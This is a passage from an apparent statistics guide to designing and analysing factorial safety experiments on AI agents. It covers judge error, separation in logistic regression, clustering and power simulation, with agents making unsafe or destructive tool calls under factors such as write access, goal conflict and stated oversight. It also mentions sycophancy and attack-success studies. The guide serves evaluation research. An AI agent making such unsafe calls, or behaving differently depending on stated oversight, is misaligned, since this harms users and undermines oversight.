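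Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the developer should do the same for each factor level. But J alone doesn't predict the required sample size well when failures are rare. The judge with 1% false positives has a J of 0.99 and the one that misses half of all failures has a J of 0.5, yet both require 14,000 samples.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes alternatives with lower variance. One of them, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a labelled subset to the judge's overall failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased if failures are more common in the labelled subset than in the experiment, which is likely when the developer has collected failures to label.

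### Judging each sample several times

A judge that misreads a sample once tends to misread it again, so rerunning it takes little compute but removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, three runs with a 1% false-positive rate would all flag the same safe sample one time in a million.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly a model's repeated judgements of the same answer are correlated. Seven open models checked each answer to a set of reasoning questions ten times, giving 52,500 judgements in total. On the main set of questions, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In their simulations, a majority vote of ten raised accuracy from 86% to almost 100%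 when errors were independent, but did not improve it when the correlation was 0.9.

In the beta-binomial model that Zhang and Martinez use, with a correlation of 0.75, requiring three runs to agree lowers the developer's false-positive rate only from 1% to 0.65%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.54%. Each additional run also gives the judge another chance to miss a real failure.

MagicSchool runs its judges up to five times on each sample and flags the sample only if every run fails it. The share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%, but the company also changed the judge models and rewrote the criteria to cover only clear, serious failures, so the effect of the repeated runs alone is unknown.

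A second judge from a different model family may be more useful than repeat runs of the first, because the two are less likely to make the same errors. When Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine 140,000 flags, it failed to confirm 94% of them. The developer could use a second judge to choose which flags people read first. The developer could also run it on unflagged samples and review those it flags, which should find missed failures faster than a random audit.

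## Fitting the model when few samples fail

Once the labels are final, the developer has 16 pairs of numbers: the samples and the failures in each configuration. Logistic regression turns them into one estimate per factor. It assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount to the log odds of failure:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β_A × A + β_B × B + … + β_G × G

Here p is the failure rate in a configuration, and each factor is coded −1 or +1. Moving factor A from −1 to +1 adds 2β_A to the log odds, so its odds ratio is e^(2β_A). If software codes the levels as 0 and 1 instead, the coefficient for the developer's doubling is 0.70 rather than 0.35, so readers need to know the coding to interpret a coefficient.

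The best-fitting coefficients maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed counts are under the model:

ln L = Σ [y × ln p + (n − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the 16 configurations, with y failures among n samples in each. There is no explicit formula for the maximum. *Factorial experimental designs and generalized linear models* (Dossou-Gbété and Tinsson, 2005) describes the usual method, Fisher scoring, which repeats a weighted linear regression until the coefficients stop changing. At the maximum, the sum of (y − np) × x is zero for every column x of the design, so the fitted number of failures at each level of each factor equals the observed number. If every configuration has the same number of samples, two experiments with the same pooled counts at each factor level get the same coefficients, even if their failures are spread differently over the configurations.

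### Ratios, differences and aliasing

A link is the function of the failure rate to which the factors add. The logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], is only one choice. For rare failures, three common links give almost the same answer:

| Link | Meaning of the effect | 0.67% against 1.33% | 33% against 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | rate ratio | 2.000 | 2.00 |
| Complementary log-log | ratio of hazards | 2.007 | 2.71 |
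| Logit | odds ratio | 2.013 | 4.00 |
| None | difference in rates | 0.67 points | 33 points |

The log link gives the easiest number to explain. It can produce fitted rates above 100%, but hardly ever does when failures are rare. The complementary log-log link, ln[−ln(1 − p)], suits agents whose episodes vary in length. If an unsafe call is equally likely at every step, doubling the number of steps doubles the exposure, and the developer can account for this by adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the model. This adjustment hides part of a factor's effect if the factor makes episodes longer. Dossou-Gbété and Tinsson propose an arcsine link, which gives every sample the same weight and keeps the estimates from a balanced factorial uncorrelated, but its coefficients have no everyday meaning.

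The choice between ratios and differences has larger consequences. Suppose the failure rates for two factors are:

| | Read only | Read and write |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls forbidden | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Instruction silent | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Write access multiplies the failure rate by 5 under both instructions, so there is no interaction on the log scale. On the logit scale there is almost none, since the two odds ratios are 5.02 and 5.10. On the difference scale, write access adds 0.4 percentage points under one instruction and 2 points under the other, an interaction of 1.6 points. If the two effects were additive, the failure rate in the last cell would be 0.9%.

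In a full factorial this is mostly a matter of presentation, but in the 16-configuration fraction it can mislead. The AB interaction shares a column with CE and FG, so the developer might investigate a nonexistent interaction between goal conflict and filler text. Three-factor interactions can cause larger errors, because factor E shares a column with ABC. Suppose A, B and C each multiply the failure rate by 5, E does nothing, and the average rate is 1%. A plain comparison of the two halves of column E then gives 0.70% against 1.30%, nearly the doubling the developer is looking for. Logistic regression on the same rates gives E an odds ratio within 2% of 1. The error is much smaller when the real effects are moderate. If A, B and C each doubled the rate, the plain comparison would give 0.96% against 1.04%.

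The factors' effects on the failure rate tend to multiply when a failure needs several steps and each factor affects a different one, such as finding a file and then having permission to delete it. The effects tend to add when the factors open separate routes to failure, and an interaction then appears on the log scale but not on the rate scale. For a first screen with a fractional design, the log or logit scale seems the better default, as long as the developer also reports the fitted rates. Some interactions exist on every scale, such as the reversed effect of positive wording in Kouzy and colleagues' study.

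The scale can also change which effects are significant. In the lawyer experiment, the effect of race was significant as a difference in reply rates, but its 95% interval included zero when Pashley and colleagues measured it as a difference in average log rates or average log odds. Their estimator takes the logarithm of each configuration's rate, so it can't be computed if any configuration has no failures. A main-effects logistic regression pools counts across configurations, which usually avoids this problem.

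### When every failure falls at one level

It can't avoid the problem if the pooled count is itself zero. Suppose failures turn out much rarer than planned, and all eight occur with write access:

| | Failures | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0 | 3,500 |
| Read and write | 8 | 3,492 |

The best estimate for write access is 8/3,500, or 0.23%. For read-only tools the best-fitting rate is zero, but a logistic model reaches zero only when the log odds are minus infinity. Any finite odds ratio gives the read-only samples some chance of failing, so a larger odds ratio always fits slightly better. The table holds the rate for write access at 0.23% and tries larger and larger odds ratios:

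| Odds ratio | Expected read-only failures | Standard error of log odds ratio | Wald z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 11.2 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 35.4 | 0.26 |

The second column shows how far the log-likelihood is below its limit, so the log-likelihood keeps rising and never reaches a maximum. Statisticians call this pattern "separation". *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* cites Albert and Anderson's general rule that finite estimates exist only if no weighted sum of the factors separates the failures from the passes. A weighted sum still counts as separating them if some samples lie on the dividing line, as the passes with write access do here.

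Each step of Fisher scoring lowers the read-only log odds by about 1, so the reported estimate depends on when the software stops. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* calls such estimates rather arbitrary and reports that checking for convergence often fails to detect the problem.

Pooled counts can also miss separation, which can occur in the developer's fraction even when every factor has failures at both levels. Suppose the agent fails only when at least two of A, B and C are at plus. Because E = ABC, the sum A + B + C − E is 2 in every configuration that can fail and −2 in the others, so all four coefficients diverge. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) reports that even experienced analysts do not reliably recognise separation by eye, and introduces an R package, divoRce, that detects it and identifies the predictors responsible.

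Fitted rates of exactly 0% or 100% are a sign that the fit may be unreliable. In a three-factor example by Dossou-Gbété and Tinsson, ordinary logistic regression gave such rates to six of the ten trials, although the true rates in five of those six were between 20% and 80%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated experiments with three predictors and a failure rate of about 1%, and found that a large fraction of the fits were unstable with 100 samples. The paper warns against reading a fitted 0 or 1 as evidence that the true probability is exactly 0 or 1.

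Separation on a single factor almost never happens when an experiment yields 70 failures and the factor doubles the failure rate. It becomes a realistic risk when failures are few and the effect is large. In Lumen-bench, the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of failure by 11. If an experiment with an effect that large yields 30 failures, there is a 7% chance that none of them occurs at the safer level.

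The last column of the table shows another problem with the Wald test, whose p-value most software prints by default. As the odds ratio grows past about 10, the standard error grows faster than the estimate, so z, the estimate divided by its standard error, falls, and the test can miss a very large effect.

Hauck and Donner described this effect in 1977, using two groups of 100. Yee (2020) reanalyses their example in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*. In the first group, 25 have the outcome, and the number in the second group varies. The Wald z falls from 8.1 when 91 of the second group have the outcome to 5.5 when 99 do, while the likelihood-ratio statistic rises from 99 to 142. Yee proves that the effect cannot occur in a two-by-two table unless the log odds ratio is at least 2 (an odds ratio of about 7.4). The developer's doubling is far below that threshold, but the prompt effect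 in Lumen-bench is above it.

### The fewest failures that can count as evidence

No method can extract much from a handful of failures. If a factor has no effect and both levels have equal numbers of samples, each failure is equally likely to fall at either level, like a coin toss. The most extreme result is that all M failures fall at the same level, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^M when either level would count. This is the smallest two-sided p-value that the exact test can give:

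| Total failures | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |

With fewer than six failures in the whole experiment, no factor can be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for seven effects lowers the threshold to 0.0071, and significance then requires at least nine failures. At a failure rate of 0.01%, collecting six failures takes about 60,000 samples.

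With the minimum of six failures, a significant result is possible but unlikely. If a factor doubles the failure rate, each failure has a two-thirds chance of occurring at the riskier level, so all six occur there only 9% of the time. With 12 failures, the exact test requires a split of at least 10 to 2, and its power to detect a doubling is 18%. With 70 failures, a split of 44 to 26 is enough and power is about 79%, so the exact test loses little power when an experiment yields as many failures as the developer planned.

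### Remedies and their drawbacks

The simplest remedy is to replace the Wald test with a likelihood-ratio test. The developer fits the model with and without the factor, doubles the difference in log-likelihood, and compares the result with 3.84, the 5% threshold of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This works under separation because the log-likelihood approaches a finite limit even though the coefficient doesn't. For eight failures at one level and none at the other, the statistic is 2 × 8 × ln 2 = 11.1, and the p-value is below 0.001. But the chi-squared approximation makes p-values too small when counts are very small. Three failures at one level and none at the other give a p-value of 0.041, whereas the exact p-value is 0.25. The likelihood-ratio test also leaves the coefficient estimate infinite.

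Exact tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, whatever the counts. Exact logistic regression extends them to several factors by considering only arrangements of the failures that keep the number of failures at each level of the other factors unchanged. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call exact tests a good solution when all variables are discrete and there is enough computing power, but warn that the amount needed may be massive. Exact tests also lose power. With eight failures, only an 8–0 split between a factor's two levels is significant, so the actual false-positive rate is 0.8% instead of 5%. Keeping the counts for six other factors fixed can also leave so few arrangements that no result could be significant.

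Firth's method makes the estimate finite by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood, equal to half the log determinant of the information matrix. For a single two-level factor, this amounts to adding half a failure and half a pass to each level. The split of 8 to 0 becomes 8.5 to 0.5, and the estimated odds ratio is about 17. The penalty also removes most of the bias of ordinary maximum likelihood, which tends to exaggerate effects in small samples. The R package *logistf* fits the model and calculates confidence intervals from the penalized likelihood instead of the standard error, which matters because the intervals are very lopsided.

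But the extra half-failures make the model overestimate the overall failure rate. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that the method adds about half a failure for every coefficient in the model. The developer's model has eight coefficients, so the fitted total is about four too high, an error of 6% with 70 failures and 20% with 20. In the paper's simulations with ten predictors, 3,000 samples and a 1% event rate, Firth's method overestimated the average rate by 18%.

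Puhr and colleagues offer two corrections, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC re-estimates only the intercept so that the average fitted rate matches the observed one. FLAC adds a variable that distinguishes the real samples from the added ones. For a factor's odds ratio, the intercept hardly matters and the plain Firth estimate is good enough. To report a difference in failure rates, the developer should use one of the corrected versions. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes how to use FLIC when calculating this difference by predicting every participant's risk under both treatments and averaging the differences.

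The related log-F penalty does not apply to the intercept, so the average predicted rate needs no correction. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* recommends log-F over maximum likelihood for small or sparse data, and reports that Firth's method performed comparably except that it inflated the average predicted rate.

A Bayesian model with a weakly informative prior, one that rules out only absurdly large effects, also keeps estimates finite. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) recommends a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5. For the log odds ratio of a two-level factor, this puts half the prior probability between odds ratios of 1/12 and 12. The scale assumes the two levels are one unit apart, so with −1 and +1 coding it should be 1.25. Fitting with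 this prior always produces an estimate, and shrinks higher-order interactions more than main effects.

The data contain almost no information about the size of a separated effect, so the prior determines much of the estimate. With a Cauchy prior, the posterior mean may not even exist. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) derives the conditions under which it does. The developer can report the posterior median or choose a prior with thinner tails. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 on the log odds ratio puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 1/7 and 7, which seems more realistic for most of the seven factors.

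King and Zeng's correction estimates the bias of maximum likelihood and subtracts it. In a simple case, the bias of the intercept is approximately (p − 0.5)/[np(1 − p)], or about −1 divided by twice the number of failures. In relative terms, the fitted rate is only 0.7% too low with 70 failures and 5% too low with ten. King and Zeng found that their estimates almost always agreed with Firth's to within half a percent. But the correction starts from the maximum likelihood estimate, so it can't help when separation makes that estimate infinite. King and Zeng add a second correction that adjusts the predicted probabilities for uncertainty in the coefficients. Puhr and colleagues show that this makes the upward bias in the average rate exactly twice that of Firth's method.

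Collecting more data until a failure appears at the safer level also removes separation. *Bring More Data!* tested this in simulations and found it adequate but inefficient compared with applying Firth's correction to the original data.

For the developer, Firth's method seems the best default for estimates, with exact tests as a check when there are fewer than about 20 failures. However, *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (2025) ranked 28 methods and found Firth's among the weaker ones when the data were not separated. Penalties such as ridge and lasso, which shrink all coefficients towards zero, did well when the data were separated. But that study was about choosing among many possible predictors, whereas a factorial experiment has a fixed list of factors and needs trustworthy intervals, which ridge regression does not provide. In Puhr and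 colleagues' simulations, ridge intervals were too wide when no predictor had an effect and too narrow when effects were moderate or large.

### Prompts that appear more than once

All these methods treat samples as independent, so when the developer runs the same prompt several times, the model needs a term for the prompt. A mixed logistic model adds an amount u to the log odds of failure for every sample from a given prompt. It treats each prompt's u as a random draw from a normal distribution, whose variance the software estimates from the data. Prompts that are more likely to produce failures have a higher u, and the factor coefficients describe how the log odds of failure for a given prompt change when its configuration changes.

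Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* to test whether a doctor's mistaken reasoning misleads medical AI. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of language models and asked for a list of possible diagnoses, running each case 20 times in each condition. In one condition, the prompt included a clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis. Each comparison had 1,220 answers per condition, but from only 61 cases. The statistical model had one coefficient for the condition and a random intercept for each case. On average, the misleading notes made the language models 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions.

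Lopez and colleagues tested each effect with a likelihood-ratio test because some success rates were close to 0% or 100%. When a condition's success rate was exactly 0% or 100%, they still reported the test but flagged the estimated effect size as unstable. This is a sensible precedent for experiments with rare failures.

The model has a random intercept, which lets some cases be harder than others, but it makes the strong assumption that the notes change the log odds equally in every case. If some cases are much more vulnerable to the notes than others, the p-values are too small for conclusions about new cases. A random slope lets the effect vary from case to case. The developer should include one when crossing prompts with configurations, if there are enough failures to estimate it.

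An odds ratio from a mixed model differs slightly from the odds ratio for the whole population of tasks. If one prompt in ten is vulnerable, the rest never fail, and a factor raises the failure rate of the vulnerable prompts from 10% to 20%, the odds ratio for a vulnerable prompt is 2.25. The overall failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, which is an odds ratio of 2.02.

For nested prompts, a beta-binomial model is often simpler, because it needs only the number of failures among each prompt's runs. The variance of that count already includes the design effect. Fitting the model estimates ρ from how strongly failures cluster within prompts. With 700 prompts run ten times each, a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, about 47 prompts should fail at least once, compared with 67 if runs were independent. The model doesn't suit crossed prompts, because it doesn't link a prompt's failure risk in one configuration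 to its risk in another.

Generalized estimating equations are a third option. They model the average failure rate and calculate a robust standard error from the variation between clusters. Zhu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging baseline covariates to analyze small cluster-randomized trials* that this standard error tends to be too small with few clusters, typically 30 or fewer. Hundreds of prompts are enough clusters, but if the developer suspects that the builds themselves differ, the configurations become the clusters, and there are only 16. Fitting eight coefficients then leaves eight degrees of freedom for estimating the variation between builds, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31.

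### One data set, several methods

An invented data set shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the developer runs 438 independent samples in each of the 16 configurations, but the failure rate is lower than expected and only 20 samples fail. None of the eight read-only configurations has a failure. The other eight have these counts:

| Configuration | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
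|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Pooling them by factor gives:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at −1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Failures at +1 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

Three factors look interesting: operator instruction (A), tool access (B) and retrieval (C). The next table shows a separate analysis of each. The first row gives differences in percentage points and the others give odds ratios, with p-values where the method provides them.

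| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in proportions | 0.29 (p = 0.025) | 0.57 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.073) |
| Logistic, Wald test | 3.0 (p = 0.033) | infinite (p ≈ 0.95) | 2.3 (p = 0.082) |
| Logistic, likelihood-ratio test | 3.0 (p = 0.022) | infinite (p < 0.001) | 2.3 (p = 0.070) |
| Exact test | 3.0 (p = 0.041) | infinite (p < 0.001) | 2.3 (p = 0.115) |
| Firth | 2.8 (p = 0.026) | 41 (p < 0.001) | 2.2 (p = 0.077) |
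| Cauchy prior, most probable value | 2.8 | 55 | 2.2 |
| King and Zeng | 2.8 | no answer | 2.2 |

Tool access has by far the strongest effect, but the Wald test fails to detect it, giving a p-value of 0.95 if the software stops fitting at an odds ratio of one million. All the other tests detect the effect easily, but its size remains very uncertain. Firth's 95% interval runs from 5.7 to about 5,200, and the exact interval from 4.9 to infinity. The developer can report that write access raises the odds of failure at least fivefold, but shouldn't rely on the point estimates of 41 and 55.

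The methods differ less for operator instruction. Every p-value is below 0.05, but none is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071, so the effect would need confirmation in a second experiment. The effect of retrieval is not significant by any method.

Real data show a similar pattern. Puhr and colleagues used seven methods to reanalyse data on 440 heart operations with 16 complications. The odds ratio for conventional surgical access, compared with a closure device, ranged from 3.1 with ridge regression to 5.66 with maximum likelihood, and Firth's method gave 5.38. All seven intervals excluded 1.

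Fitting all seven factors together changes the estimates slightly. The odds ratio for operator instruction rises from 3.0 to 3.6 (p = 0.020, likelihood-ratio test), and the odds ratio for retrieval from 2.3 to 2.8. The odds ratio for stated oversight (E) changes direction, from 1.2 to 0.7, but neither value is close to significant.

This happens because the read-only half contains no failures, so it gives no information about how the other factors multiply the failure rate. That information comes only from the eight configurations with write access. In those eight, B is always plus, so E = ABC becomes E = AC. This leaves a resolution III design, in which the main effect of stated oversight is aliased with the interaction between operator instruction and retrieval. One very strong factor can therefore remove the protection against such aliasing that a resolution IV design normally gives. The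 next experiment should keep write access on and use a new set of 16 configurations for the other six factors.

### Reading null results

Filler text (G) had ten failures at each level, so its odds ratio is exactly 1, but this is weak evidence that filler text is harmless. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 2.7, so filler text could cut failures by more than half or more than double them. With 20 failures in total, an exact test detects a doubling only about 30% of the time, so the nonsignificant result mostly reflects the small size of the experiment.

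To claim that a factor has no important effect, the developer has to choose in advance what counts as important and then show that the confidence interval lies inside those limits. If the limits are a halving and a doubling, an equivalence test at the 5% level requires the 90% interval to fall between 0.5 and 2. This test has 80% power with about 71 failures if the true ratio is 1. Showing that an effect is smaller than a doubling takes about as much data as detecting a doubling.

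If a configuration has no failures in n independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n samples pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

For configuration 3, with 438 samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.68%. The main-effects model estimates the rate at about 0.10% by using data from the other configurations with write access, and that estimate is reliable only if the factors do not interact on the logit scale. The eight read-only configurations had no failures in 3,504 samples, which gives an upper bound of 0.086% on their average failure rate. One of the eight could still have a failure rate of 0.68% if the other seven never failed.

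The rule also assumes that samples are independent and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the bound for one configuration rises from 0.68% to 0.86%, and repeated prompts raise it further. Showing that one configuration fails in less than 0.1% of samples takes about 3,000 independent samples with no failures, or 48,000 for all 16 configurations.

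## Checking the plan by simulation

The developer used formulas to set a target of 7,000 samples, then adjusted it separately for clustering and judge errors. The real experiment will have both at once, and its analysis may not match any formula. The developer can test the whole plan with Monte Carlo simulation, which means generating many datasets with known effects, running the planned analysis on each, and counting how often it finds those effects.

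Simulation may add little when samples are independent and the number of failures is moderate. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) checked sample-size formulas for clinical studies and found them well calibrated for small to moderate effects, even for a disease that affects 5% of people. The formulas were less accurate for large effects in sparse data, where they tended to overstate uncertainty.

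With very few failures, the log-ratio formula can instead overstate power. If an experiment yields ten failures, the formula gives 18% power to detect a doubling. But an exact test reaches significance only if the failures split at least 9 to 1, so its power is only 10%.

Correlation between runs of the same prompt causes larger errors. At an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the nested plan with 700 prompts run ten times each has 53% power to detect a doubling if the test accounts for the clustering. An ordinary logistic regression that ignores the clustering would detect a doubling about 73% of the time, close to the developer's target of 80%, but it would also flag a factor with no effect about 15% of the time.

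*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used formulas to plan a clustered study. The formulas gave sample sizes of 796 responses per condition to distinguish rates of 50% and 57%, and 1,839 responses in total to detect an odds ratio of 1.3. Both figures assume independent responses, but the study collected repeated responses to some prompts and used an analysis method for clustered data. The paper reasonably treats the figures as approximate benchmarks, but they don't give the power of the analysis it used.

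The usual power formulas describe an unpenalized fit, so they don't directly apply to penalized methods such as Firth's. UVA StatLab's *Logistic Regression* notes that closed formulas exist for only a limited number of cases and suggests simulation for more complex models.

### The basic procedure

1. Fix the design (for the developer, 16 configurations with 438 samples each) and choose a coefficient for every factor.
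2. Calculate each configuration's failure rate from the coefficients, and generate a random pass or failure for every sample.
3. Fit the model planned for the real data.
4. Record which factors the test declares significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. A factor's power is the share of simulated experiments in which it is significant.

JMP's *Conduct Prospective Power Analysis for a Nonlinear Model* (2020), a statistical software tutorial, follows these steps for six factors that may affect whether a manufactured part passes inspection. The experiment has 60 runs, and the factors' coefficients range from 0.5 to 1. In 500 simulated experiments, a likelihood-ratio test detected the strongest factor 85% of the time and the weakest 37% of the time.

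Sixty runs are enough for the strongest factors only because the intercept is 0, which makes the pass rate 50% when all the factors are at their midpoints. If the intercept were −4.6, that rate would be 1%, and the 60 runs would contain about two passes.

### From guessed failure rates to coefficients

Most people find it easier to guess failure rates than coefficients. To convert the rates to coefficients, the developer takes the log odds of each rate, which are −5.00 for 0.67% and −4.30 for 1.33%. With levels coded as −1 and +1, the factor's coefficient is half the difference between the two log odds, 0.35, and the intercept is their midpoint, −4.65.

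To simulate two factors and their interaction, the developer guesses four failure rates, one for each cell. In the two-by-two example with operator instruction and goal conflict, these were 0.40%, 0.80%, 0.93% and 1.87%. The intercept is the average of the four log odds, −4.74. For each factor's coefficient, the developer adds the log odds of the two cells where the factor is at +1, subtracts the other two, and divides by 4. This gives 0.35 for the instruction and 0.43 for goal conflict. For the interaction, the developer adds the log odds of the two cells where the factors have the same sign, subtracts the other two, and again divides by 4. The result is close to zero, 0.001, because each factor multiplies the failure rate by about the same amount whatever the level of the other. University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Estimation for Logistic Regression* shows how to simulate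 power for this kind of model in R.

The intercept controls the average failure rate, but strong factors also raise it, because a rise in the log odds adds more failures than an equal fall removes. With an intercept of −4.60, the log odds of 1%, and one factor that doubles the failure rate, the average is 1.06%. If all seven factors doubled the rate, the average would be 1.59%, and the developer would have to lower the intercept to −5.08 to bring the average back to 1%. About 42% of all failures would then come from configuration 16, where every factor is at +1.

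The easiest way to find the right intercept is to try values until the 16 failure rates have the intended average. Puhr and colleagues also chose the intercept to set the event rate in their simulations, and used only combinations of rate and sample size with more than 20 expected events.

### Adding prompts, judge errors and failed fits

The basic procedure assumes independent samples, a perfect judge, a known failure rate and a model that always fits. The developer can relax all four assumptions.

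To model differences between prompts, the simulation can draw a random vulnerability for each prompt, with an average of 1, and multiply the configuration's failure rate by it. A gamma distribution with shape p/ρ gives roughly the intended intraclass correlation ρ, where p is the average failure rate. At p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the shape is 0.1, so most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often. The developer could instead add a normally distributed amount to each prompt's log odds, as a mixed model does, but this changes the average rate. A standard deviation of 1 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%, so the developer has to lower the intercept by about 0.5 to bring it back to 1%.

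To account for judge errors, the simulation replaces each true failure probability with the probability that the judge flags a failure, calculated from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. These can differ between the levels of a factor. To account for uncertainty about the failure rate, the simulation draws a new average rate for each simulated experiment.

The developer also needs a rule for fits that fail to converge. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* and found that only 23% mentioned missing results of this kind and 14% explained how they handled them.

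Discarding failed fits can bias the power estimate, because the failed fits are often those with the strongest evidence. Suppose an experiment is expected to produce 20 failures, and one factor makes failures ten times as common. In about 16% of simulated experiments, no failures occur at the safer level and ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate. If the developer counts these as missed effects, the estimated power can't exceed 84%. It is better to use the fallback the developer would use on the real data, such as an exact test, and to report how often it was needed. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol, fixes its convergence rules and number of simulations before the main experiment.

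The pseudocode below is for the paired plan, which runs every prompt in two mirror-image configurations:

```
beta = 0.35 for factor A, 0 for factors B to G
repeat 1,000 times:
    rate = random draw from the plausible average failure rates
    b0   = intercept that makes the 16 failure rates average to rate
    for each of the 8 mirror-image pairs of configurations:
        for each of 438 new prompts:
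            v = random gamma draw with mean 1 and shape rate / rho
            for each of the 2 configurations in the pair:
                p = v * inverse_logit(b0 + sum(beta * signs)), at most 1
                q = Se * p + (1 - Sp) * (1 - p)
                flag = 1 with probability q, otherwise 0
    fit the planned model to all the flags
    if the fit fails, use the fallback test and count the failed fit
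    save the p-values, the estimates and the flags per configuration
power for A = share of the 1,000 p-values for A that are below 0.05
```

The simulated experiment has to match the real one. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, first simulated one call per cell of its design, although the study averaged two or three. Correcting this made the power figures roughly twice as favourable. Scripts from other studies also need checking before reuse. The one in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) defaults to 40% unsafe answers and a treatment effect of 10 percentage points, a reduction that is impossible if the starting rate is 1%.

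A simulation also can't reveal a problem that the developer leaves out of it. The pseudocode has no interactions, so it can't show that an interaction among operator instruction, tool access and retrieval can make stated oversight look harmful. At least one scenario should include that interaction, to measure how often the analysis attributes the effect to the wrong factor.

### What to record

The simulation produces other results worth saving besides power. The table gives approximate values for 7,000 independent samples, a perfect judge and one factor that doubles the failure rate. The developer can also check the code against the table, since a simulation with the same settings should give similar numbers.

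| Quantity | Average failure rate 1% | Average failure rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the factor that doubles the rate | 80% | 51% |
| False-positive rate for a factor with no effect | 5% | 5% |
| All failures at one level of the doubling factor | almost never | almost never |
| At least one configuration with no failures | 37% | 92% |
| Average estimated rate ratio when significant (true value 2) | 2.2 | 2.7 |

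To measure the false-positive rate, the developer sets all seven coefficients to zero and reruns the simulation. In the paired plan with ρ = 0.1, an ordinary logistic regression would give a rate of about 4% instead of 5%, because it ignores that differences between prompts cancel. This loss is small, but the 15% rate with nested prompts would be a reason to change the analysis.

Configurations with no failures are common, but they matter mainly if the analysis uses each configuration's rate separately. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* also records the number of events, whether every sample had the same outcome, and the share of extreme fitted probabilities. These measures help explain unstable fits.

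The last row of the table shows how much significant results exaggerate the effect. With 20 expected failures, a true doubling that reaches significance would look like a ratio of about 3.4. If the developer expects to publish any significant result, this exaggeration may be a better argument for a larger experiment than the power figure.

Real runs can provide some of the same checks without an invented model. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared runs of the same undefended agent, so every difference between them was noise. When one random seed governed a whole run, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what it would be if the test cases were independent. By a normal approximation, a test that assumes independence would give false alarms about 13% of the time.

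The study also planted artificial defences by making random cases fail in half of an agent's 12 runs. For one agent, a randomization test on all 12 runs detected a planted effect of 2 percentage points 74.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a standard paired test on one run per side. The developer could do the same with pilot data, but a pilot with three failures gives very little to resample.

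### How many simulated experiments to run

A power estimate from simulation has sampling error. Each simulated experiment either detects the effect or doesn't, so with R simulated experiments the standard error is √[power × (1 − power)/R]. For 80% power and 1,000 simulated experiments, it is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) gives standard errors, also for 1,000 simulations, of 0.69 points when the estimated percentage is 95% and 1.58 points when it is 50%, which is the maximum. The standard error for a 5% false-positive rate is also 0.69 points.

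*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) advises choosing enough repetitions to make the Monte Carlo error acceptably small, and reporting that error with the results. A thousand repetitions are enough to distinguish 80% power from 70%, but not from 79%. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* reports a more cautious figure, 0.901, which is the lower end of the 95% interval for power in its least favourable scenario.

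### When the base rate is uncertain

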